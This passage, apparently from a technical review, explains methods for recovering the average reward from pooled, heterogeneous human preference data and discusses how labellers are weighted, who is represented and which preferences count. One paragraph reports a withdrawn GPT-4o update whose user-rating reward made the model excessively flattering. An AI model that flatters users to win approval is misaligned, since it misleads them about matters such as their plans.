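Pooled choices do not determine the average reward. A developer who wants to maximise it must either assume something about how people disagree or record something besides the choices. Some methods need no information about who answered, and others need a separate set of comparisons for every user type.

### Anonymous choices and symmetric disagreement

If disagreement is symmetric, the response that wins most comparisons in a pair also has the higher average reward. The developer then only needs a reward function that agrees with the majority on every pair. Standard training minimises cross-entropy loss, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood, so the fit depends on the size of each majority as well as its direction. Because a single reward function usually cannot match all the sizes, the fit may get the direction of a narrow majority wrong while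 matching the size of a large one more closely. In an earlier example, a beat both b and c in 60% of comparisons and b beat c in 90%, but standard training ranked b first.

Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which replaces cross-entropy with classification loss. This loss counts an error only when the reward function scores the rejected response above the chosen one. Ranking a above b produces errors in 40% of comparisons between the two, while ranking b above a produces errors in 60%, so the sign estimator ranks a higher. Under symmetry, the average reward agrees with the majority on every pair, so no other reward function makes fewer errors.

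The loss depends only on which response scores higher, so it cannot determine the size of the gaps between rewards. Average rewards of 0, 1 and 3 for three responses produce the same ranking as 0, 2 and 3. But at λ = 1, with a uniform reference policy, the average policy produces the middle response 11% of the time in the first case and 26% in the second.

The gaps are less of a problem if rewards are weighted sums of a response's features. Suppose the majority switches sides exactly when one response's extra unit of warmth is matched by two extra units of length in the other. Warmth's average weight must then be twice that of length. With enough varied pairs, these ratios determine all the average weights up to a common multiple. That multiple matters little, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the policy as halving λ, which developers have to choose anyway.

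Aouad and colleagues prove that, for these linear rewards, the angle between the estimated and true weights shrinks as n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the usual n^(−1/2) rate. The sign estimator is slower because the direction of the weights depends on pairs with nearly equal average rewards, where majorities are narrow. Earlier methods that allow equally varied preferences are far slower still. Their error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d) with d features, so halving it with ten features would take about a thousand times as much data.

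Classification loss is also hard to minimise. A tiny change in the reward function usually leaves every ranking the same, so the loss provides no gradient for training to follow. Aouad and colleagues replace the jump from zero to one with a smooth S-curve and make it steeper as training proceeds. A more common remedy is a convex loss, which is easier to minimise, but the standard choice is logistic loss, the same cross-entropy that Aouad and colleagues set out to replace.

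On the 200 survey-based personas that GPT-4o-mini played, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63 to about 41 degrees. It also reduced the share of pairs ranked differently from the true average from about 12% to 8%. With 12 times the variance in the personas' weights, standard training was 74 degrees off and misranked 18% of pairs, while the sign estimator was 50 degrees off and misranked 11%.

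The set-up did not force the personas' preferences to be symmetric, so the sign estimator may tolerate some asymmetry. However, Aouad and colleagues generated the choices from a linear Bradley-Terry model, so the test does not show how well the estimator works when people choose in other ways. The estimator also cannot help when a small group has much more at stake. In the earlier example where 80% of users mildly like warmth and 20% strongly dislike it, it would wrongly favour warmer replies, as standard training does.

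Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, also works with anonymous choices, but it estimates how much people's rewards for a response vary. The reward model gives each response a distribution of scores, described for example by a mean and a variance, instead of one number. The predicted chance that y beats z is the chance that a score drawn from y's distribution exceeds one drawn from z's. Results across many pairs provide evidence about the variation. A response that beats excellent replies 30% of the time and loses to poor ones 30% of the time may divide people, whereas one everyone finds middling would usually lose to excellent replies and beat poor ones.

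The same pattern could also come from raters who agree but often answer carelessly. Pooled choices alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so the estimated spread depends on assumptions about the shape of the distributions and on treating the two scores as independent. The mean of the learned distribution may therefore not be the average reward. The method is more useful as a warning, because developers can use a wide spread to identify where to collect better data. A cautious developer can also score each response by the low end of its distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this made their model less likely to prefer harmful answers when prompts were designed to elicit them.

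### Anonymous choices with response times

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so response times provide information about the strength of a preference that the choice alone does not. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate the average reward without recording who answered.

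They rely on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology. A person comparing y with z accumulates noisy evidence at an average rate v, which is positive if they prefer y and negative if they prefer z. They pick y if the total reaches a threshold a, and z if it reaches −a. The chance of picking y is σ(2av), so the Bradley-Terry model still holds, with a reward difference of 2av. The average decision time is (a/v) · tanh(av), where tanh is another S-shaped curve, running from −1 to 1.

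With a threshold of 1, a person with a reward difference of 10 takes 0.2 units of time on average to choose, and a person with a difference of 100 takes 0.02. Both almost always pick the response they prefer, so their choices look the same even though the second person decides ten times as fast.

Response times can distinguish populations that make identical choices. In an earlier example, 67.6% of users gained 1 from a response and 32.4% lost 4, and the response won half of its comparisons. In this model, choosing the response would take 0.92 units of time on average and choosing the alternative would take 0.64, because people with strong preferences make most of the choices for the alternative. In the mirror-image population, where gains and losses are reversed, the two times would be swapped.

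Echenique and colleagues count each choice as positive or negative depending on which response the person picked, and multiply it by a weight that depends on the time taken. With a threshold of 1, the weight is 9 for a choice made after 0.1 units of time, about 1 after 0.5 units, and 0.16 after 1 unit. They prove that the expected value of the weighted choice equals the average drift, whatever the mix of preferences. If the threshold is unknown, they estimate it from how rare very fast answers are.

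The method assumes that all labellers have the same threshold, meaning they are equally cautious. A careful labeller who takes longer to make the same choice would appear to care less. Because fast answers get large weights, somebody who clicks without reading could count more than anyone else, and a labeller could do this deliberately to gain influence.

Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 98 people's choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They fitted each person's preferences separately, averaged the fits, and checked how well they could recover that average from anonymous choices. Using response times, they came within about 4 degrees of it, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for standard training. However, these choices involved only an amount and a delay. Two long chatbot answers take much longer to read, and differences in reading speed could easily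 hide differences in decision time. Standard preference datasets do not yet record response times, though it would cost developers little to start.

### Two answers from the same person

A dataset can record that the same person made two comparisons without identifying that person. Shirali and colleagues use this information to estimate how much reward differences vary from person to person, which cannot be estimated from pooled choices.

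Let P be the chance that a random person picks y over z, and let Q be the chance that a random person, asked twice, picks y both times. If the two answers are independent for any given person, then

P = sum over types u of w_u · σ(d_u)

Q = sum over types u of w_u · σ(d_u)².

If everybody has the same preference, Q equals P². If people differ, Q is larger, because those who like y tend to pick it both times and those who dislike it tend to pick it neither time. Q − P² is the variance across people in the probability of choosing y. One answer per person is enough to estimate P but not Q, so it can't be used to tell whether people agree or are divided.

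To convert the variance of probabilities into a variance of reward differences, Shirali and colleagues use the slope of the logistic curve at the average difference:

V = (Q − P²) / σ′(d̄)².

Asking people the same question twice would not work well in practice, because they might remember their first answer and repeat it. Shirali and colleagues instead train a network on answers that the same person gave to different pairs. The network predicts the chance that one person would give a particular answer to each of two pairs, and they enter the same pair twice to get Q. The estimate therefore depends on how well the network generalises to repeated pairs, which the data may not contain.

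They use V to correct DPO. Standard DPO predicts that a person picks y with probability σ(h), where h is the reward difference implied by the policy. Corrected DPO predicts

σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V,

which is the variance expansion for pooled probabilities with an adjustable strength α. Setting α = 0 gives standard DPO, and the theory suggests α = 1.

Suppose half of users prefer y by 2 and the other half are indifferent. The average difference is 1, but y wins 69.0% of comparisons, so standard DPO would infer a difference of only 0.80. If each person answers twice, 51.3% pick y both times, whereas 47.7% would if everyone had the same preference. With this information, the corrected formula gives a difference of 1.01.

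The correction is approximate and can fail when people disagree strongly. In both the earlier population split 67.6% to 32.4% and its mirror image, a person asked twice picks the response both times with probability 36%. Two linked answers about this pair are therefore enough to tell that people disagree, but not which side cares more. Three linked answers would be enough to tell which side cares more, because the chance that a person picks the response all three times is 26% in the first population and 32% in the second.

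In the earlier simulation with positions on a circle, standard DPO favoured the middle. Corrected DPO with α = 1 favoured the outer positions, as the average policy does, and larger values of α brought it closer to the average policy. This suggests that the approximation corrects too little. Shirali and colleagues could make this comparison because they knew the true rewards. A developer who didn't know them would have no obvious way to choose α.

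### A label from every type

With more information about annotators, a developer can recover the average exactly. Shirali and colleagues show that if there are m equally common user types and one person of each type judges every pair, the developer can do this by keeping only the pairs on which all m people agree.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a person of type u picks y are σ(d_u) / σ(−d_u), which equals e^(d_u). The odds that everybody picks y rather than everybody picking z are the product of these odds, so the exponents add up:

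P(all pick y, given that all agree) = σ(sum over types u of d_u) = σ(m · d̄).

Pooling averages the probabilities, which flattens strong preferences. Unanimous verdicts multiply the odds, which preserves them. Take three users whose reward differences are +2, +2 and −5:

| | Reward difference | Chance of picking y | Chance of picking z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user | +2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Second user | +2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
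| Third user | −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| All three | sum −1 | 0.0052 | 0.0141 |

The average reward difference between y and z is −1/3, so z has the higher average reward, but y wins 59% of the pooled choices. All three users choose y with probability 0.0052 and z with probability 0.0141, so y wins 0.0052 / (0.0052 + 0.0141), or 27%, of unanimous verdicts, which is σ(−1). Dividing the log-odds of −1 by the number of users, three, gives the correct average of −1/3.

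Shirali and colleagues turn this into a loss by applying DPO only to the unanimous pairs and multiplying the policy's reward difference by m. With unlimited data, minimizing this loss gives the average policy. The same idea works for unequal weights if a type with twice the weight supplies two independent labels.

This method needs a lot of data. The three users agree only about 2% of the time, so a developer would need about 155,000 labels to get 1,000 unanimous verdicts. Agreement becomes rarer as the number of user types grows. Even if everyone were indifferent between the options, ten people would agree only 0.2% of the time.

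Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly on these labels and leads to the average policy for every possible set of preferences must discard all pairs with disagreement. The theorem assumes the Bradley-Terry model and a loss that depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give them.

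The proof uses cases in which some types have strong preferences that exactly cancel. Their verdicts almost always conflict, but the average depends only on the remaining types. For the loss to be right whichever types cancel, a split verdict must have no effect on the policy. The theorem leaves open whether a developer with only three types, as in the example, could use split verdicts.

Even given the theorem, split verdicts over many pairs show what each type wants, but a developer has to learn each type's reward separately to use that information.

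### What the Llama experiment shows

Shirali and colleagues also tried the unanimity loss in their Llama-3-8B experiment, where three artificial user types chose responses by length. The roughly 161,000 training pairs came from the HH-RLHF dataset. The standard runs, reported earlier, used one label per pair from a randomly chosen type. The table compares how often the models ranked test pairs in the same order as the true average reward.

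| | Standard loss | Unanimity loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO policy | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The figures are averages over five training runs with different random seeds. Agreement rose for every seed, although the gain for DPO ranged from 1 to almost 9 percentage points.

The experiment does not test how discarding data affects the results. For each pair, the researchers simulated the three types' choices repeatedly until all three agreed, so every pair in the dataset got a unanimous label. Real annotators cannot do this. The three users in the example above would need about 52 rounds to agree on one pair. The unanimity runs therefore used far more simulated choices than the standard runs, and a fair comparison would give both the same number.

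With artificial types, the researchers know the true average and can measure how close a method comes to it. The experiment shows that the unanimity loss works in a large network and not only in theory. But each artificial person followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, belonged to one of three known types, and cared only about length, which a network can easily detect. The experiment cannot show whether real people fall into a few types, or whether a developer could identify those types well enough to have one member of each label every pair.

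### Averaging separate reward models

A developer with enough comparisons from each type of user can fit one reward model per type and average them. Shirali and colleagues suggest using the average to relabel the preference dataset and then running DPO on it, which avoids reinforcement learning. This method uses every original label to fit one of the reward models.

The new labels should be drawn at random with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. In the example of the three users, the average difference is −1/3, so y should win with probability σ(−1/3), or 42%. If the developer instead always marked z as the winner, DPO would push the probability of z relative to y up without limit, because no finite reward difference makes a choice certain under the model.

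The main difficulty is collecting enough data on each type of user. Suppose each person compares y and z once, and the developer fits a separate reward function to each person, with a penalty on large rewards to keep the estimates finite. The estimated reward difference between y and z is then the same positive number for everyone who picked y and the same negative number for everyone who picked z. The average difference therefore depends only on the share of people who picked y, which the developer could already calculate from the pooled data. Fitting separate reward functions helps only when the developer has several answers from each person or can use data from similar people.

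One option is to assume that people differ only in how reliably they choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models with a "rationality" parameter for each annotator, a personal version of choice sharpness. These models need little data per person, but they assume that everybody would rank the responses the same way if they made no mistakes, which rules out the disagreements that make averaging difficult.

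A method can share representations across users and still allow real disagreement between them. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses everyone's data to learn how responses resemble each other, along with a few prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences. It models each user as a blend of the prototypes, and only the proportions differ between users. With two prototypes, one user might be 80% the first and 20% the second.

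In one version of PAL, the reward is linear in these proportions, so the average reward is the reward of a user with average proportions. Chen and colleagues suggest using this average user as a first guess for a new user. However, this version represents both responses and prototypes by vectors of length one, so all rewards lie between −1 and 1. This limits how strongly anyone can appear to care, much as rescaling people's rewards does. The prototypes also limit which tastes the model can represent. If both prototypes like polite replies, no blend of them can describe a user who prefers rude ones.

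PAL predicted new users' choices between summaries with 92% accuracy after ten comparisons from each, nearly matching its accuracy for users in its training data. An earlier personalised method achieved 55%. But Chen and colleagues also used artificial preferences based on length, with a majority who liked longer summaries and a minority who liked shorter ones. Two prototypes fit two such groups perfectly, so the result gives little evidence of how many comparisons or prototypes real users would require.

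Clustering is a simpler way to share data. The developer assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. This assumes that people within a cluster want the same things. Any disagreement within a cluster distorts its reward model, just as it does in standard training.

Mixture models replace the firm assignment with a probability that each person belongs to each type. Suppose two types are equally common. One picks the warmer reply 88% of the time, and the other chooses at random. If somebody picks the warmer reply three times in a row, the probability that they belong to the first type rises from 50% to 85%. Expectation-maximisation, the usual fitting method, alternates between calculating these probabilities and refitting each type's rewards, with each person's data weighted by the probabilities. It also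 estimates how common each type is, which gives the user weights for the people in the dataset.

Expectation-maximisation requires the developer to choose the number of types, and it can converge to a poor solution. Shirali and colleagues note that the types may not be identifiable without further assumptions. In their simulation with personas, Aouad and colleagues tested a version that assigns each persona to one type, using five comparisons from each simulated user. Two types gave better results than standard training, but three or five types gave worse results than two, perhaps because each type had too little data. The sign estimator did better than all of them without using information about which answers came from the same user.

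Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, ran a small test with real annotators, using annotator IDs in a dataset of human judgements about summaries of Reddit posts. They sorted 21 annotators into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. A single model for all 21 predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, while the two cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% for their own groups.

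All three figures are barely better than guessing, and Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary. They do not report how the single model performed on each group, so the small gains might only reflect which annotators were easier to predict. They also did not average the two reward models. The dataset may have made large gains unlikely, since Chen and colleagues note that researchers often collect preference data under strict rubrics. Annotators who follow the same instructions reveal less about their own tastes than users would.

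A more informative test would collect many comparisons from each of several hundred ordinary chatbot users. Researchers could fit each person's rewards separately and use the average as the target, as Echenique and colleagues did for choices about money. They could then give each method only the information it needs, such as anonymous choices or two linked answers per person, and measure how close it comes to the target with the same number of labels. The disagreements between users would be real, although the target would contain errors and depend on how the researchers made people's rewards comparable.

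## Whose preferences are collected and how much each person counts

Every method for recovering the average reward averages over the people who supplied the data. If their preferences differ from those of the people the developer wants to serve, even a perfect method gives the wrong average, and more data of the same kind makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

### Labellers, users, bystanders and the public

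The phrase "human preferences" can refer to the preferences of at least four groups. Labellers compare responses, usually for pay. Users send prompts and read the answers. Others don't use the model but are affected by its output. For example, if a recruiter asks a model to rank job applications, the applicants have the most at stake. The public, including people who never use a model, also has an interest in how a widely used one discusses elections or vaccines.

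A sample that represents the public may not represent the people who use language models. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* includes British and American samples matched to each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity. But 16% of the dataset's 1,500 participants, surveyed in late 2023, did not report ever having used a language model. A developer who wanted to know what users prefer might give those people no weight.

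Labellers also often judge by somebody else's standards. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) audited what five companies had published about their training data. He points out that Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could follow both instructions and choose a different response under each. Comparisons made under guidelines therefore partly reflect the developer's preferences. Participants in PRISM received no guidelines on what makes a response good, because it was meant to record their own views.

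### Weights that nobody chose

A user type's target share is the weight the developer wants it to have, and its data share is the fraction of comparisons it supplies. Standard training counts every comparison equally, so each type's weight is its data share unless the developer intervenes.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data in an early dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They gave every comparison equal weight, but left out those where the worker had expressed the weakest available preference. Workers who often expressed strong preferences therefore got more comparisons into the dataset than cautious workers did.

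Screening can reduce a person's weight in the average to zero. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly by how well their rankings agreed with the researchers', so people who disagreed were less likely to become labellers. Bai and colleagues did not screen for agreement, and later found that their workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

When feedback comes from users, the weights depend on who chooses to give it. Many people never click a rating button, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Developers can also filter the feedback. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users responses from a stronger and a weaker model, estimating from each user's record how attentive they are, and training only on the attentive users' choices. This removes careless clicks, but a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would also look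 inattentive.

The weights can also vary by topic, because people often rate answers to prompts they wrote themselves. PRISM tested whether personal characteristics predicted which topics people raised. About 11% of the associations were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. A dataset could therefore give each region the right share overall, even if most of its judgements on abortion came from Americans.

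### Correcting the shares

Suppose 10% of users supply 60% of the comparisons, and these heavy users like terse replies more than other users do. The developer wants every user to count equally.

| | Heavy users | Everybody else |
|---|---|---|
| Target share | 10% | 90% |
| Data share | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of picking the terse reply | 80% | 40% |
| Corrected weight of each comparison | 0.17 | 2.25 |

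In the raw data, the terse reply wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64% of comparisons. If each user counted equally, it would win only 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 44%. The heavy users reverse the majority because each of them counts 13.5 times as much as a lighter user.

The repair is to multiply each comparison's contribution to the training loss by

target share of its type / data share of its type.

The heavy users' comparisons then have a total weight of 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.1, and everyone else's have 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9, as intended. The same formula works for individuals. If everyone has the same target share, each of a person's comparisons has a weight inversely proportional to the number they made.

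Reweighting requires a record of each user's type. It also assumes that the users of each type who gave feedback resemble those who did not. If only the angriest light users give feedback, a weight of 2.25 amplifies views that other light users may not share.

### What reweighting costs

Unequal weights make estimates noisier, because a few comparisons now carry much of the result. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

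n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

This is roughly the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give an equally precise estimate. If all weights are equal, it is the actual number, n. With the correction above, it becomes

n_eff = n / [sum over types u of (target share of u)² / (data share of u)].

In the example, the denominator is 0.1²/0.6 + 0.9²/0.4 = 2.04, so 10,000 weighted comparisons give about as much precision as 4,900 unweighted ones. This loss is usually worth accepting, because the uncorrected data give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

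Weighting is harder for small groups. Suppose 5% of users speak a language in which the developer has collected only 10 of the 10,000 comparisons. Each of those 10 gets a weight of 50, about 53 times the weight of any other comparison, and the effective sample size falls to about 2,900. That figure describes the estimate for the whole population, while what the model learns about the group still depends on only 10 choices. If one person made all 10, that person's preferences represent 5% of users.

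Capping the weights reduces the noise but restores some of the bias. With a cap of 10, the group would have about 1% of the influence instead of 5%.

It is better to recruit more people from the group. If the developer took 20% of the comparisons from the group and weighted them down to 5%, the effective sample size would be about 8,800, and the group's preferences would be estimated from 2,000 choices. Without such recruitment, smaller groups require larger datasets. In the personalised training method of Brodkey and colleagues, the error for a group depends on the total number of sampled users times the group's share, so a group half as common needs a dataset twice as large for the same guarantee.

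The formula can also count people instead of comparisons, weighting each person by their share of the data. In Anthropic's early dataset, 20 workers supplied 80% of the data, so the formula gives an effective sample of at most 31 people, however many others supplied the rest. Collecting more comparisons from the same 20 workers would not raise that number.

### What reweighting leaves uncorrected

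Weighting each group by its correct share of users does not make the pooled reward equal the average reward. In an earlier example, 70% of users gained 1 from a response and 30% lost 4, so its average reward was lower than the alternative's. Suppose the 30% supply only 10% of the comparisons. The response then wins 66% of the raw comparisons. Reweighting lowers this to 51.7%, the same as in a perfectly representative dataset, but the response still wins because pooled training gives too little weight to strong preferences.

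The result would reverse only if the minority received more than 32.4% of the weight. A developer could justify such a weight only by knowing how strong each group's preferences are, and with that knowledge could average the rewards directly. If the developer fits a separate reward function for each type of user, the developer applies the target shares when averaging the functions. The types' shares in the data then affect only how accurately each function is estimated.

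### Who has been represented

The early labeller pools were small and highly educated. The table uses figures that PRISM compiled from the labellers who answered demographic surveys.

| | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 19 of 40 | 28 | 1,500 |
| Living in the United States | 17% | 100% | 26% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 50% |
| With a university degree | 89% | 71% | 59% |

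*LaMDA* (2022), a Google paper on an early dialogue model, acknowledges the same problem, noting that its crowdworkers might not fully reflect the user base and that people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, a 2023 paper by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with those of the American public. Such a comparison can show whether a trained model favours anybody, which demographic figures do not. The study used 15 Pew Research Center polls, most with about 100 questions and thousands of respondents, and calculated the distribution of opinion in 60 demographic groups. According to Chalkidis's summary, models trained on human feedback tended to reflect the views of liberal, high-income, well-educated Americans, while models without that training were closer to people with low incomes and moderate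 views.

This suggests that preference training shifted the models' opinions, but the shift could have come from developers' guidelines and example answers rather than labellers' opinions. Few of the surveyed contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues lived in the United States, so a model's opinions may resemble those of an American group even if no one in that group labelled its data.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) looks for the same bias one step earlier, in the reward models. It ranks the answers to survey questions by the reward each receives and compares the rankings with different groups' opinions. Reward models consistently favoured some groups over others, but the match with people's opinions varied more between reward models than between groups. A developer's choice of off-the-shelf reward model may therefore affect representation more than adjusting group weights would.

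PRISM provides more direct evidence that the choice of raters affects other people. Its participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses. The researchers then repeatedly drew a small group of people, picked the model that group rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited everybody else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that served the population badly. In the American sample, models chosen only by men served the population worse than models chosen by a representative group.

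When 100 white Americans chose the model, average ratings across the whole population were higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white people were worse off. A representative group of raters therefore does not guarantee the highest average. These averages also treat one person's 80 out of 100 as equal to another's, although PRISM warns that its ratings are not easily comparable between people. Its participants were all English-speaking crowdworkers, and 65% were white.

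### When the options leave people out

Survey participants may have no way to express what they want. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, each participant chose from an ordinary model response and three hand-picked ones, which included opposing values such as tradition and secular reasoning. The researchers scored participants by the values in the responses they chose, and 21 language models by the values in their answers to the same prompts.

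People's scores spread widely in every country, but the models' English answers clustered toward secular reasoning and self-expression, in a region that matched only 41% of people's scores. The 41% does not estimate how many users are satisfied, because the researchers selected the prompts and responses to bring out differences in values. When a model produced four responses to a prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values. A labeller who wanted such a response would usually have to choose among four they did not want, and reweighting cannot recover a preference that the options never tested.

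Asking one model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on ordinary responses and on these deliberately varied ones, using GPT-4o to simulate people who held a given set of values. Models trained on the varied responses expressed those values better than the original models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, while models trained on ordinary responses did so little more often than chance.

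The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English. The comparisons came from 3,603 paid annotators, who made a median of 67 each, and at least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of participants as 15,000, but that is the number of people in the separate survey. Community Alignment records which person made each comparison, so other researchers can choose how much weight to give each person. They can't do this with Anthropic's early public dataset, which does not separate the choices by annotator.

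### What developers disclose

Outsiders usually cannot calculate each person's share of the data behind a commercial model. Chalkidis used published documentation to answer ten questions about six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, covering releases up to GPT-5 in August 2025, and graded each answer from 0 to 4. Only early OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta projects gave detailed information, and disclosure then declined or stopped.

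Meta reported collecting about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but not how many people made them or who they were. The documentation for Claude 4, released in May 2025, says that Anthropic works with data platforms that manage the workers, but gives no demographic breakdown. Chalkidis found nothing about labellers in OpenAI's documents from after the GPT-3.5 generation.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the model had become excessively flattering. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. It also noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

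The episode shows that feedback from users is not necessarily better than feedback from paid labellers. Users know what they want from an answer, but a quick rating records how the answer felt at the time. Someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may regret the answer a year later.

### From labellers to the authors of instructions

Developers increasingly use a language model to make the comparisons. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a model picks which of two responses fits them better. These labels can replace human ones in training. Chalkidis reports that model-generated data made up most of the post-training data for some of the models he audited.

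*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* argues that using a model to judge comparisons moves decisions from the people who contribute data to the judging model and those who prompt it. A labeller who makes 100 of a million comparisons contributes 0.01% of the data, while a person who adds one sentence to the judging model's instructions can affect every comparison it makes.

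Outsiders can read a written document and object to particular sentences, which they cannot do with a reward model. But principles such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm" do not specify how much help justifies how much risk. The judge fills that gap with whatever it learned in earlier training. Judges also bring their own assumptions. PRISM used GPT-4-turbo to sort participants' descriptions of their ethnicity, and the model classified people who had answered "American" as white. The researchers corrected the labels by hand, but a developer could not do that for millions of comparisons.

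Public consultation can give more people a say in the text. Chalkidis describes an experiment involving Anthropic in which about 1,000 American adults helped draft principles. A model trained on these principles was less socially biased on many measures than one trained on Anthropic's own, and it engaged more readily with contentious topics. He thinks a later addition to Claude's principles, on respect for disability rights, probably came from this work. OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and reported in *Collective alignment* (2025) that it had changed some passages as a result.

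In both cases, the company still chose the participants, the questions and which suggestions to adopt. Consultation therefore lets the public influence the text but doesn't give their views a fixed weight.

### Which shares to aim for

Developers who can correct the shares still have to decide what they should be. Shirali and colleagues count each person equally. This is simple and hard to manipulate, and nobody has to justify giving one person less weight than another. But it leaves open which people to count. Americans are about 4% of the world's population and a much larger proportion of many products' users, so their combined weight depends heavily on whether the average covers humanity or a product's users. Equal shares also give somebody with a passing interest in a question as much weight as somebody who depends on the answer.

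Weighting by use counts a person who sends 50 prompts a day 50 times as much as a person who sends one. The average then measures how good the typical response is for the person who reads it, which is a natural aim for a product. But use depends partly on how well the model already serves people. Suppose two groups are equally large, but one sends twice as many prompts because the model suits it better. That group gets two thirds of the weight, so the next version suits it better still, and the other group may leave. Use also depends on money and free time. Ouyang and colleagues limited the number of prompts they took from each customer, which reduces the extra weight that heavy users get.

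Weighting by stake gives more influence to the people whom an answer affects most, including those who never see it. This is attractive for a model that ranks job applicants or advises on tenancy disputes. However, it can count the stakes twice. If one person has ten times as much at stake as another and the rewards already reflect this, giving that person ten times the weight makes them count a hundred times as much. Stake weights make sense only if the developer has put everybody's rewards on the same scale, or if the rewards fail to capture what is at stake. Somebody must also judge the stakes, and people have a reason to exaggerate their own.

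A developer might instead give extra weight to disadvantaged people, either because the same improvement may matter more to somebody who has few other sources of advice or because earlier data neglected them. Ordinary reweighting to equal shares already corrects that neglect. Going further requires deciding who is disadvantaged, and broad categories will include some comfortable people and miss some poor ones. Extra weight may also have little effect. Doubling the weight of every member of a group that makes up 10% of users raises the group's share to only 18%, so a large majority that disagrees can still prevail. A guaranteed minimum would be a more reliable way to prevent serious harm to a group.

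The answers to most everyday prompts mainly affect the person asking, so counting the preferences of everyone who sends such prompts equally seems the best starting point.

### Preferences that might not count

All these schemes weight people, but it is also possible to count every person and leave out some of their preferences. PRISM raises the question of whether there are limits to "legitimate" human feedback. Developers already set such limits when they forbid a model to help with certain weapons, whatever users would prefer.

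Malicious preferences are the easiest to justify excluding. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the utilities that society should add up. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, which gives no reason to help people hurt each other. Such preferences are hard to identify, however, because a wish to see a fraudster punished may come from spite or from a sense of justice, and a comparison between two responses does not record the motive. Excluding preferences also weakens any argument based on Harsanyi's earlier theorem, because its Pareto premise covers all of people's actual preferences. A developer would have to restate the premise for the preferences that remain.

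Ill-informed preferences are more common. A user may prefer a response with a wrong dosage because it sounds more confident. PRISM gives the example of people who want models to behave like humans despite evidence that this can harm users. Harsanyi's remedy is to count the preferences people would have if they were fully informed, but the developer has to guess what those are and may mistake its own tastes or commercial interests for better information. The remedy is riskiest when the developer treats someone's way of life as an error, and safest when independent evidence settles the question, as it does for a dosage.

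When rewards are averaged, users' preferences about other people's lives can outweigh those people's own preferences. Suppose 20% of users want frank information about contraception and value receiving it at 3. The other 80% never ask for it, but value others receiving it at −1. The average reward for providing the information is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so a model that maximizes the average should withhold it. If only preferences about one's own life count, the average is 0.6 and the model should provide it. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that counting such "external" preferences is a form of double counting, because some people's views about others' lives then add to or subtract from those others' own claims.

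But developers should want to count some preferences about other people's lives. If a user asks how to track a former partner's phone, most labellers would reject a helpful answer. If the developer excludes the labellers' preference because it concerns other people's lives, the only remaining preference might be the stalker's. The former partner has a personal preference that would count on any view, but will rarely be among the labellers or the users who rate that response. Excluding preferences about other people's lives is therefore safe only if the average includes the people whom the response affects.

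## What averaging does to minorities, and the alternatives

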